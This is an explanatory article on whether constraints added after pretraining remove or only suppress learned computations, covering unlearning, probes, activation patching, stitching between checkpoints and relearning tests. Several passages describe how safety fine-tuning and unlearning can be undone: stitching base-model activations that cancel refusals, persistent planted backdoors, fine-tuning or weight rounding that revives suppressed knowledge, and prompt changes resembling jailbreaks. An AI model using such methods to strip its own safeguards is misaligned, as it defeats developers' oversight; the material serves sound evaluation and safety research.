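# Can training constraints imposed after pretraining undo structure formed during it?

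## What a constraint added after pretraining can do to existing structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit (a "neuron") acts on another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The network's layers turn the input step by step into more abstract patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, says that the training process finds these patterns without people specifying them.

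Large language models acquire most of their patterns in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which they learn to predict a large and varied collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model for some purpose by continuing to train the pretrained weights on far less data. Often they also want to remove something the model has learned, such as laboratory knowledge they don't want to distribute, a habit of flattering users, or a way of reaching answers that auditors cannot follow. To do this, they add a late constraint, which is a restriction on training or architecture that did not exist during pretraining. Whether the constraint changes the computation that pretraining built or only bypasses it depends on what it does to individual weights.

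### Loss, gradients and circuits

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.69, and 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient, written g, is a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and all the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

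w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice engineers estimate g from a small random batch of examples, so every step contains some noise.

Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing that weight would change the loss. It has no separate step for removing unused weights. If a computation stops affecting the loss, its gradient is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves it in place indefinitely.

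Interpretability researchers describe what a network's weights compute in terms of features and circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neuron outputs, and that features joined by weights form circuits. In an image classifier, for instance, they traced how a car detector is built from features for wheels and windows. Definitions have since become more cautious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a structure as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses that concept. They define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose components jointly contribute to some behaviour. They also warn that the structure a researcher finds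 may be one of several, which matters to anyone who plans to delete a circuit. For example, a model may also represent refusal somewhere other than the direction that turns its refusals on and off.

### Removal, suppression and prevention

When a constraint added after pretraining stops an unwanted behaviour, it may have removed the underlying computation from the weights. The test of removal is whether recovering the computation takes about as much training as learning it the first time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets the same gold standard for removing capabilities from a model.

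But the constraint may equally well suppress the computation, which then stays in the weights but no longer affects the output. Suppression can look identical to removal from the outside until someone finds a prompt, or a little extra training, that brings the behaviour back.

Prevention means that the constraint stops a model from forming a computation it did not already have. This can be just what a developer needs, but it is easy to mistake for removal. An engineer might constrain a model during fine-tuning, look for some feature afterwards, find none, and conclude that the constraint destroys such features, when pretraining had never produced one.

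Unlearning can be measured by how much further training a model needs to relearn what was removed, but there are other measures. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) compares the treated model with one retrained from scratch without the data in question. Lowering the probability of certain outputs, overwriting an answer and training a model to refuse all fail this test, because none of these objectives aims at similarity to the retrained model. The two measures can rank models differently. A retrained model may still answer passably on the forbidden topic if the remaining data contain the information, so a model that stops answering questions on the topic could be further from the retrained one than a model that still answers them. For a developer worried about misuse, the amount of training needed to relearn is the more useful measure, since it shows how much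 training an attacker would have to do.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, chose biology as the unwanted knowledge in models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each treated model needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million tokens. A model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted material towards a random direction, needed 13 million. By this test, RMU only suppressed the knowledge, since the weights still held much of what a model without it would have had to learn.

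Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models with known abilities and found that fine-tuning mostly left an ability intact and added a thin learned transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Further training on a task where the old ability was useful revived it after a few gradient steps. They infer that, even without an attacker, a company could strip the safety wrapper from a model by fine-tuning it on something that looks unrelated, and the company would have no particular reason to check whether this had happened.

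Legal duties raise the same difficulty. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) describes a mismatch between unlearning methods and what people in law and policy hope to achieve with them, such as removing one person's data from a model's parameters. If a model has only stopped reciting the data, it is not clear that it has met a demand for removal.

Suppression can still be useful when outsiders can reach a model only through the developer's servers, because they cannot fine-tune it freely. In that case, according to DeepMind's report, making a capability even somewhat harder to restore reduces the risk. That protection disappears once the weights are public.

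The timing of the intervention seems to matter a good deal. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model of about a billion parameters on text from which they had filtered most medical documents. An attacker needed to train it on 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's medical performance. RMU, applied after pretraining, raised this to 0.15 million, while training against medical documents at intervals throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. Even 2.09 million tokens is tiny next to the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining, so none of these defences would hold off a determined attacker for long. But the large gap between the last two figures is a reason to ask what a constraint added after pretraining can do to weights that have already settled.

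### Masks, penalties and deletions

A gradient mask blocks updates to chosen weights. Let m be a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per weight, and let ⊙ mean multiplication entry by entry. The update becomes:

w ← w − η(m ⊙ g)

Where m is zero, the weight keeps its current value. The network still uses that weight to compute its outputs, because the mask affects only learning. Masking a trained circuit therefore preserves it. However, popular optimizers (the programs that carry out the updates) can also change a weight for reasons other than its current gradient. They may carry over momentum from earlier steps, or shrink every weight slightly at each step as a separate operation. An engineer who wants to freeze a weight has to switch these off as well.

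A penalty adds a term to the loss, which changes how training updates the weights. The standard example is weight decay, which *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) writes as ½λ‖w‖², or half the sum of the squared weights times a strength λ. The slope of this term for a single weight is λw, so it pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size, whether or not the task needs that weight. If the task does need it, the original loss opposes the pull.

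Deletion, or ablation, sets a weight or a whole component to zero in a single step. What happens next depends on whether training continues and whether the engineer holds the deleted part at zero.

### An example with two weights

The smallest model that separates these cases has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each input has mean zero and variance one, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

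In the first case, the inputs are redundant. Both carry the same signal x, which is also the target. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1. Training from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss and both slopes are zero. These weights define the pretrained model.

Masking the gradient of w₂ at this point changes nothing, because the slopes are already zero. w₂ continues to supply half of the output however long training runs. If the same mask had been applied at (0, 0), only w₁ could have changed, and training would have ended at (1, 0). So with the same data and the same final loss, the mask prevents the second pathway from forming if it is applied early, but preserves it if it is applied late.

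A penalty behaves differently. Adding ½λw₂² to the pretrained model's loss, with λ = 0.01, changes the slope for w₂ to w₁ + w₂ − 1 + λw₂ and leaves the slope for w₁ unchanged. Both slopes are zero only at (1, 0), so training converges to that point, but slowly. The penalty lowers w₂ at the rate λw₂, which leaves the output slightly below the target, so the original loss raises both weights equally. Each weight is raised at about half the rate at which the penalty lowers w₂. The net decay rate of w₂ is therefore about λ/2, or 0.005, which gives it a half-life of about 139 time units.

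Time here is measured in gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, where one unit corresponds to 1/η updates. At η = 0.01, the half-life is nearly 14,000 updates. An engineer who stopped after 100 time units would find w₂ still at about 0.30 and might well report that the penalty had failed. The engineer couldn't tell from the task loss that the transfer was under way, because the loss never rises above a few millionths during it.

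The penalty in this example applies only to w₂. Ordinary weight decay on both weights would leave them at about 0.4975 each. Two halves have a smaller sum of squares than a one and a zero, so weight decay favours the duplicated arrangement. To remove a redundant pathway, a penalty has to be stronger on that pathway than on its substitute.

In the redundant case, deleting a weight does not permanently remove the function it helped compute. Setting w₂ to zero halves the output and raises the loss to 0.125. If training continues with w₂ held at zero, w₁ rises to 1 and restores the original output exactly, closing half of the remaining gap every 0.7 time units. If w₂ is free to change, both weights rise together and stop at (0.75, 0.25), so w₂ partly recovers.

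In the independent case, the inputs are uncorrelated and the target is x₁ + x₂. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², and pretraining ends at (1, 1). A mask on w₂ again preserves that weight. The penalty that eventually drove w₂ to zero in the redundant case now barely reduces it. The weight settles at 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.990 for λ = 0.01. Halving w₂ would take λ = 1, a penalty a hundred times stronger. Deleting w₂ and holding it at zero leaves a permanent loss of ½, because x₁ contains no information about x₂ and so w₁ cannot compensate.

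To model suppression, we start from the independent model at (1, 1), change the target to x₁ alone, and add a weight w₃ that also multiplies x₂ and starts at zero. The output now contains x₂ multiplied by (w₂ + w₃), and the new loss is minimized when that sum is zero. The loss has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent stops at w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = −0.5. If w₂ is masked from updates, it stays at 1 and w₃ stops at −1. In both cases x₂ no longer affects the output, but only because w₃ cancels the pathway through w₂, which remains. Deleting w₃ restores x₂ to the output, at half strength in the first case and full strength in the second. This is a small example of the kind of wrapper that Jain and colleagues described.

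The arithmetic gives testable predictions for real networks. Masks imposed after pretraining should preserve the structure they cover. Penalties should remove redundant structure, often slowly, but barely change structure that the task needs. Deletion should remove a function only if nothing else in the network can take it over.

### Where real networks may depart from the example

Studies of grokking give some reason to expect the prediction to hold beyond toy models. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an explanation that resembles the redundant case. A memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training data, and weight decay shifts strength towards the more efficient one, which produces larger outputs from smaller weights.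 In their simplified model, the less efficient circuit may vanish or only shrink, depending on how outputs scale with the parameters. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, observed a "cleanup" phase in a small trained network, during which the memorised solution faded after the general circuit was complete.

In both of these works, though, weight decay was part of training from the start, so they show that a penalty can clear a redundant circuit, but not that a penalty introduced late will do so. Golatkar and colleagues introduced weight decay late in the training of image classifiers and found that it changed the weights without improving accuracy on new images.

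Deleting a component may not remove the behaviour it supports, because other parts of the network can compensate. Barez and colleagues mention this "hydra effect" as one reason why locating a component does not guarantee control over the behaviour. In the same way, w₁ grows to replace w₂, but in a large model nobody has a full list of the parts that could compensate.

Two complications have no counterpart in the example. One is representation drift, a gradual change in how a model encodes the same information as training goes on. In the redundant case, both weights receive the same gradient, so the difference between them can never change unless a mask or a penalty changes it. Real networks lack this symmetry, and the noise in each batch moves their weights even when the average gradient is zero. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*,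 pretrained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before decaying.

Luo and colleagues attribute the decay to accumulated noise. A steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas random pushes move it in proportion to the square root of that number. They used the learning rate to tell the two apart. Dividing it by three should make a change driven by a steady push take three times as many steps, and one driven by noise nine times as many. The suppression of the output followed the first pattern and the decay of the representations followed the second. So a computation that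 receives no gradient survives for a long time, but perhaps not indefinitely, and a sufficiently long fine-tuning run might remove by accident what a short one only suppresses. A mask would stop this drift in the weights it covers, but not in the earlier layers that feed them.

The other complication is that features that share weights can interfere with each other. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Barez and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and say they arise partly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A penalty or deletion aimed at that neuron's response to cats would also affect its response to cars.

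Training on everything else can also weaken a feature that nobody has targeted. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) isolates this effect in a small model with known features, where training the other outputs can weaken a feature even though its own output contributes nothing to the loss. So if a feature weakens after a late constraint, the constraint may have had little to do with it. Running the same fine-tuning without the constraint would show whether the feature weakens anyway.

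## Testing whether a computation is gone or only unused

When an unwanted behaviour stops after an engineer imposes a constraint, the computation behind it may remain in the model. The engineer can investigate by trying more inputs, training probes on the model's activations, patching activations within the model, stitching activations between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), or retraining the model and timing how quickly the behaviour returns. These tests are listed roughly from the weakest evidence of removal to the strongest. All of them are better at finding a computation that survived than at showing that none did.

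### Behaviour

Ordinary test questions show whether the constraint holds for ordinary users, while unusual inputs, such as rewordings, other languages or long role-plays, show whether it depends on how someone asks. If even one rewording brings back a fact that the model could not have worked out from the prompt, the weights still hold that fact. Failing to recover the fact, even after a thousand attempts, is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because nobody can try every input.

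Even identical outputs would not show that a computation is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A randomly initialised model that had imitated the same oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's speed, so the bilingual model's advantage came from its pretrained weights.

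### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. But as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may not use that information in any later computation.

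The example with two weights shows how a probe can mislead. After the target changed to x₁ alone, w₂ and w₃ cancelled, so x₂ no longer affected the output. A probe on the inputs would still recover x₂ perfectly, but it would do so equally well if both weights were zero. We therefore cannot tell from the probe's success whether the computation was suppressed or removed.

Real models also encode information their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on sentence pairs in the past tense, where tense could not help because it never varied. Probes read tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors. With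 random initial vectors, it fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter into strings at random, and probes still detected the letter well above chance.

A probe may also memorise its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. If a probe does nearly as well on the control as on the real property, its accuracy is poor evidence about the model. A more direct baseline for a claim of removal is the same probe trained on a model that never learned the material.

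*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a test of whether a model uses a property, rather than whether the property is present in its activations. The test deletes the property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. If performance stays the same, the model probably did not need the property. It might still be able to use the property again after more training, though, which is the concern with suppression.

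Probes can also fail when the information is still present. A linear probe reads along one direction in activation space. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that encodes a property by 90 degrees and adjusts the later weights to match, the model's output stays the same, but the old probe detects nothing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes that fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information remained fully recoverable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

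Probes trained before the constraint sometimes keep working after it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that they carried over to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. But an engineer can't rely on this, so they should train fresh probes at every layer after the constraint, as Luo and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments. If the fresh probes fail too, the information has probably left the activations, at least in any form a linear probe can read.

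Some readouts need no classifier. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated intermediate activations into candidate words and counted how often a supposedly forgotten name appeared among the top ten while the model did not output it. Of 398 unlearned models, 85% scored higher than a model that had never learned the names. Models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps of retraining to recover (rank correlation −0.70), but the score was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return.

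They also trained the model against the score. On a scale where 0 is the never-trained model and 1 is the original, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The model did better on the test even though it had forgotten less. Anyone who uses a test as a training target therefore needs a different test to judge the result.

### Activation patching within one model

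Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations carried information that the later layers use.

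Patching a single direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens with a tiny network in which one unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while another feeds the output but never varies. A patch along the sum of the two uses the first unit's variation to change the second, which changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in a real language model, patching one direction cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer gave −8% on the same measure. Patching the whole layer is therefore a useful check on a single-direction result.

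Someone testing whether a computation was removed may want to find a dormant pathway that still works when a patch activates it. But the patch does not show whether pretraining built that pathway for the computation or whether unrelated weights happen to change the output.

A more basic problem is that, to supply the activations, the researcher needs at least one input on which the computation still runs. If the constraint has stopped it from running on any input, the activations have to come from another model, most obviously the same model before the constraint was imposed.

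### Activation stitching between checkpoints

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, developed this into a systematic test. They run two checkpoints, a donor and a receiver, on the same text. After layer l, they replace the receiver's activations with the donor's, and the receiver's remaining layers complete the answer. They do this at every token, including the ones the model generates. With H for the activations after layer l, the operation is:

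stitched output = receiver(x), with H(receiver) replaced by H(donor) at layer l

The method changes no weights and is equivalent to running a composite model with the donor's first l layers and the receiver's remaining ones. If the stitch comes near the end, the output will almost certainly resemble the donor's, because the donor has done nearly all the computation. Stitches at intermediate depth are the informative ones. The method needs the internal activations of both checkpoints, which developers and auditors often have, and they can use it to diagnose how far a piece of training has reached.

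Sharma and Trivedi first took six base models and their fine-tuned, aligned versions, and gave them 100 harmful requests. As they moved the stitch deeper, refusals generally became rarer. They then located the depth at which the refusal rate was halfway back from the aligned model's level to the base model's:

| Model | Depth at the halfway point |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | about 31% |
| Mistral-7B | about 31% |
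| OLMo-2-13B | about 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 75% |
| Tülu-3-8B (built on Llama 3.1) | about 88% |

In Llama-2-7B, more than two thirds of the fine-tuned layers still ran after the stitch, but they did not restore the refusals. When the later layers of a fine-tuned model receive its predecessor's activations, they can still process them and tend to produce the predecessor's behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi call this representational inertia. One would expect it if fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper around existing computations.

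Simply disturbing the network does not produce the effect. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, the base model's activations reduced refusals from 97% to 28% of responses, while with random noise of the same size the rate was 98%. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish.

Besides the six aligned models, the study's thirteen pairs include three unlearned models, two that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and two with planted backdoors. Stitching moved all of them towards their earlier behaviour, but at very different depths. The broad misalignment had almost vanished by about 40% depth, while one of the backdoors kept working almost perfectly until about 55%. Depth also varies between behaviours within one model. In Tülu-3-8B, sycophancy reverted by 25% depth, far earlier than refusal.

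I would not read much into the exact percentages.

In the study's appendix, the halfway layer is 21 or 22 of 32 for Tülu-3-8B, about two thirds of the way through, and 17 or 24 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the analysis. The training method also affects the result. When Sharma and Trivedi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B themselves on refusal examples, updating all the weights put the halfway point 10 to 19 layers later than LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, and in two runs refusal never fell halfway.

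Some stitched outputs degenerate into loops, fragments or gibberish, and the refusal rates in the table exclude them. These outputs made up at most 10% of the total for five of the six models, but 52% for Llama-2-7B, where degeneration began at around 30% depth. At layer 10 of that model, 28 of 100 responses were refusals, 34 were compliant and 38 were degenerate, so most of the lost refusals were replaced by degenerate responses rather than compliant ones.

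A reversal at layer l also does not prove that fine-tuning made its changes below that layer. The later layers may have changed too, but not enough to overcome the donor's activations. Sharma and Trivedi checked this with a reverse stitch, which feeds the output of the fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model's later layers. For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, this installed the behaviour at about the depth where the original stitch had removed it, which suggests that the change lies in the earlier layers. For sycophancy in Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, the reverse stitch never raised the rate of sycophancy to that of the fine-tuned model.

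The most serious limit of using stitching to test for removal is that the donor may supply the missing knowledge. On multiple-choice biology questions, the original model scored 65% and a version unlearned with RMU scored 30%. Stitching the original's activations into the unlearned model at layer 6 raised the score to 63%. Sharma and Trivedi then gave the donor the same questions with the answer options in a different order. The stitched model picked the letter that was right for the donor's version 61% of the time and the letter that was right for its own version only 13% of the time, which shows that the answer came from the donor's activations.

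*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this even more clearly. Stitching activations into a model that had never seen the facts in question, and so had no suppressed knowledge of them to uncover, raised its accuracy from 61% to 100%.

Sharma and Trivedi tested what knowledge remained in the RMU model itself by adjusting its activations using only information computed from that model. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, while random adjustments of the same size had no effect. Some of the knowledge had therefore survived in the RMU model, which the stitch alone could not have shown.

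For knowledge, it makes more sense to stitch in the opposite direction. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, insert the constrained model's activations into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. They repeat this with activations from a model that never saw the material, and compare:

erasure at a layer = drop with the constrained model's activations ÷ drop with the never-trained model's activations

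If the drops were 0.3 and 2.0, for example, erasure would be 0.15, and most of the knowledge would still be in the activations. The overall score is an average across layers, weighted toward those that carry more of the knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo compared this score with 19 other measures on models trained with and without the material. It separated the two groups best, ranking the models correctly in 97% of pairs with one model from each group.

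However, this score measures activations, and a constraint can scramble those while leaving most weights unchanged. The RMU model, for instance, differs from the original in only three layers. Testing what the other weights can still contribute requires training the model again.

### The relearning test

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the idea in 1885 in his research on human memory. People relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time, and he called the difference savings. The equivalent test for a neural network involves three models:

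- the constrained model;
- the model before the constraint, which sets the performance to aim for and confirms that there was something to lose;
- a naive model, with the same design and training except that it never learned the material.

The tester trains the constrained and naive models on the same data with the same settings, and counts the steps each needs to reach the target. The saving is:

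saving = 1 − (steps needed by the constrained model ÷ steps needed by the naive model)

If, for example, the constrained model needs 100 steps and the naive model 2,000, the saving is 1 − 100/2,000, or 95%, which would be strong evidence of suppression. A saving near zero means that the constrained model has to learn the material almost from scratch. The RMU biology result described earlier, measured in tokens instead of steps (13 million against 92 million), gives a saving of 86%. The comparison with a naive model is essential because recovery in 100 steps would mean little if a naive model needed only 110.

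The speed-up in relearning can be much smaller after ordinary forgetting. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers on German and then switched them to French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the system scored on shuffled inputs. Yet the models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French needed to learn it. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a French-only model reduced this advantage most, so the earliest layers probably held much of what remained of the German training.

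*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) found a saving of similar size for single facts. Zhou taught a language model invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and then trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten the invented ones. As controls, the model had also seen other names and answers equally often, but never paired correctly. Relearning a partly forgotten fact took about 0.69 fewer updates than learning a control fact, a saving of roughly 18% of the updates that a completely new fact required.

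### What distorts the saving

The learning rate can greatly change the result. Both models may fail to reach the target in the time available if it is too low, while too high a rate may destroy what is left of the old computation before the model can use it. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore ran their test at several learning rates and reported the strongest recovery. The learning rate during the earlier training also matters. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual reduction late in training because it could have preserved traces of the first language.

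A relearning set that contains the test answers teaches them to both models, so it is cleaner to retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others, as Song and colleagues did. If the facts are unrelated, the naive model has no way to learn the test answers, so a larger gain in the constrained model points to recovery. If the naive model then never reaches the target, it is better to compare how many facts each model gets right. Results can also differ between datasets. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, the unlearned models recovered less than a retrained control on handwritten digits but more on faces.

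Related knowledge can raise or lower the score. A naive model already trained on a lot of chemistry will learn toxicology quickly, which makes the saving look smaller. If the naive model lacks background that the constrained model has, the saving looks larger. Plantinga and colleagues controlled for this by adding models that had started with English, a relative of German, before moving to French. Compared with these models, the saving was 12.8% instead of 14.3%, so most of it came from German itself.

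A badly damaged model can also appear to have forgotten. Zhou tried a harsher form of training that made the taught and control facts almost indistinguishable, but only because the model had stopped working. Zhou excluded this form of training because any saving measured after it would have been meaningless.

The relearning test can miss suppression entirely, as the example with two weights shows. In the suppressed model, w₂ is 0.5 and w₃ is −0.5. Retraining it to output x₁ + x₂ means raising their sum from 0 to 1. A naive model with both weights at zero needs the same increase and learns it at the same speed, so the saving is zero. Yet deleting w₃ would immediately restore half of the x₂ signal. A large network will usually show some saving, because it still has the features that feed the old pathway, which a naive model would have to build. But retraining is not always the fastest way to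 restore a suppressed computation. Song and colleagues cite work in which storing the weights at lower precision restored much of the unlearned knowledge, because the rounding erased the small changes that unlearning had made.

The largest practical obstacle is obtaining the naive model, since few developers will repeat a pretraining run just to get a control. For isolated facts, they can instead use Zhou's approach of teaching the same model comparable facts it has never seen and counting the steps. For a broad ability like reading Korean, the only option may be to run the whole comparison on smaller models and hope the result carries over.

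### The order to run them in

The cheap tests should come first, because any of them may settle the question:

1. Check that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks. If it doesn't, repair it or discard it before testing anything else.
2. Try ordinary inputs, then unusual ones. If the behaviour returns, the constraint only suppressed it, and there is no need to go on.
3. Train fresh probes at every layer of the constrained and naive models. If some inputs still seem to trigger the computation, use patching to see whether the model relies on it.
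4. Stitch the constrained model's activations into the original, with the naive model as the baseline. A low erasure score means that the knowledge is still there.
5. Round the weights to lower precision and test the behaviour again. Then run the relearning test at several learning rates, with separate facts for training and testing.

The word "removed" is justified if the constrained model looks no different from a naive one in steps 2 to 4, rounding brings nothing back, and the saving is close to zero even at the learning rate that most favours recovery. "Close to zero" should mean within the range that separates naive models trained from different random seeds, and that range needs measuring beforehand. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if their outputs differed by less than 0.03 on a standard measure of distance, but models with identical histories and different seeds already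 differed by 0.040. Without a naive model or a good substitute, a developer can report the amount of retraining that failed to bring the behaviour back, but should not call the behaviour removed.

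## What ordinary fine-tuning changes and leaves in place

Fine-tuning changes a model even without an added constraint, so to know what a late constraint did, a developer needs to know what fine-tuning alone would have done. At the low learning rates developers normally use, fine-tuning mostly redirects the computations that pretraining built, and many abilities that seem lost come back quickly. Fine-tuning can also do lasting damage, but seldom to the parts of the model a developer would want to change.

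### Wrappers in models with known abilities

The idea of a wrapper comes from Jain and colleagues, who wanted to study models whose abilities were already known. In one set of experiments, they used Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, to build a model that counted the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b instead. In another set, they trained a model of about 3 million parameters on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating text. Each string included a marker naming the task, such as counting a's, and ended with the answer. The share of counting questions about b ranged from 0.1% to 30% during pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model only on counting b.

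They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data, by making the number of b's exactly one more than the number of a's. If f(x) is the number of a's in the string x, a model can then get the right answer from

f(x) + 1

without learning to count b's at all. The old ability f stays as it was, and the added step is the wrapper. Models that had rarely met b in pretraining took the shortcut when every fine-tuning string allowed it. They did well on test strings where the shortcut worked and badly on the rest. Models that had met b often mostly avoided it, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

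Jain and colleagues tried to locate the wrapper by deleting it. If the loss on the original task (counting a's) has slope g with respect to a weight w, setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −gw. They therefore deleted the neurons with the largest gw, since those were doing the most harm to the original task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and made the counting of b's worse. Deleting so few neurons could hardly create a counting procedure, so the original one had almost certainly survived fine-tuning.

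Linear probes could still usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, with much the same pattern across layers as in the original model. Their accuracy dropped only when b had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested.

Jain and colleagues next ran a relearning test, which they call reverse fine-tuning, on models that had spent 10,000 updates learning to count only b's. The models counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 updates if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if it had been rare. A control model that had first learned to count b's and had never counted a's needed about 4,500 updates, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Relearning therefore took at least 78% fewer updates than the control when b had been common, but only about a third fewer when it had been rare. Their summary of this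 as revival after "only a few gradient steps" understates the number of updates needed.

The researchers also tried to force the ability out by training the model to give the number of b's whenever the marker asked for a's. The ability came back about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. In another variant, the pretraining data used several markers for the same counting task. After fine-tuning with one of them, the model could no longer count a's when given that marker. If b had been common in pretraining, though, it still counted a's perfectly when given the other markers, much as a jailbroken model shows a suppressed ability when the prompt is changed.

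How far the old ability survives depends on the learning rate and the data. At a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, the compiled model still used information from the a's in each string even after learning to count b's. That pattern changed only at a tenth of the average pretraining rate, and only when the data contained no shortcut. So fine-tuning is not guaranteed to produce a wrapper. In these experiments, a small change to the old ability was often enough to produce the new answer, so there was little pressure on gradient descent to build anything else.

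### From children's stories to copyrighted books

For a more realistic check, Jain and colleagues pretrained a 91-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories labeled for features such as dialogue or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned it to stop writing twists. The mildest method left stories with twists out of the data. A harsher one also added the label "Twist" to stories without twists, and a third put that label on stories with foreshadowing instead. Finally, they retrained each model on stories with twists, along with a control model that had never seen any. The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

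| Model | Before retraining | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Left out, label added to other stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Left out, foreshadowing relabelled | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the control, because both models started at 12%. After 30 updates the fine-tuned model was well ahead, but by 3,000 the control had caught up. Nearly all of these figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably rests on about 16 stories, and the drop from 88% to 50% in the third row is likely to be noise. The loss is a steadier measure, and on stories with twists the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the control never reached. The first row also shows that little changes when a developer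 merely stops training on something, since almost half of the stories still had twists.

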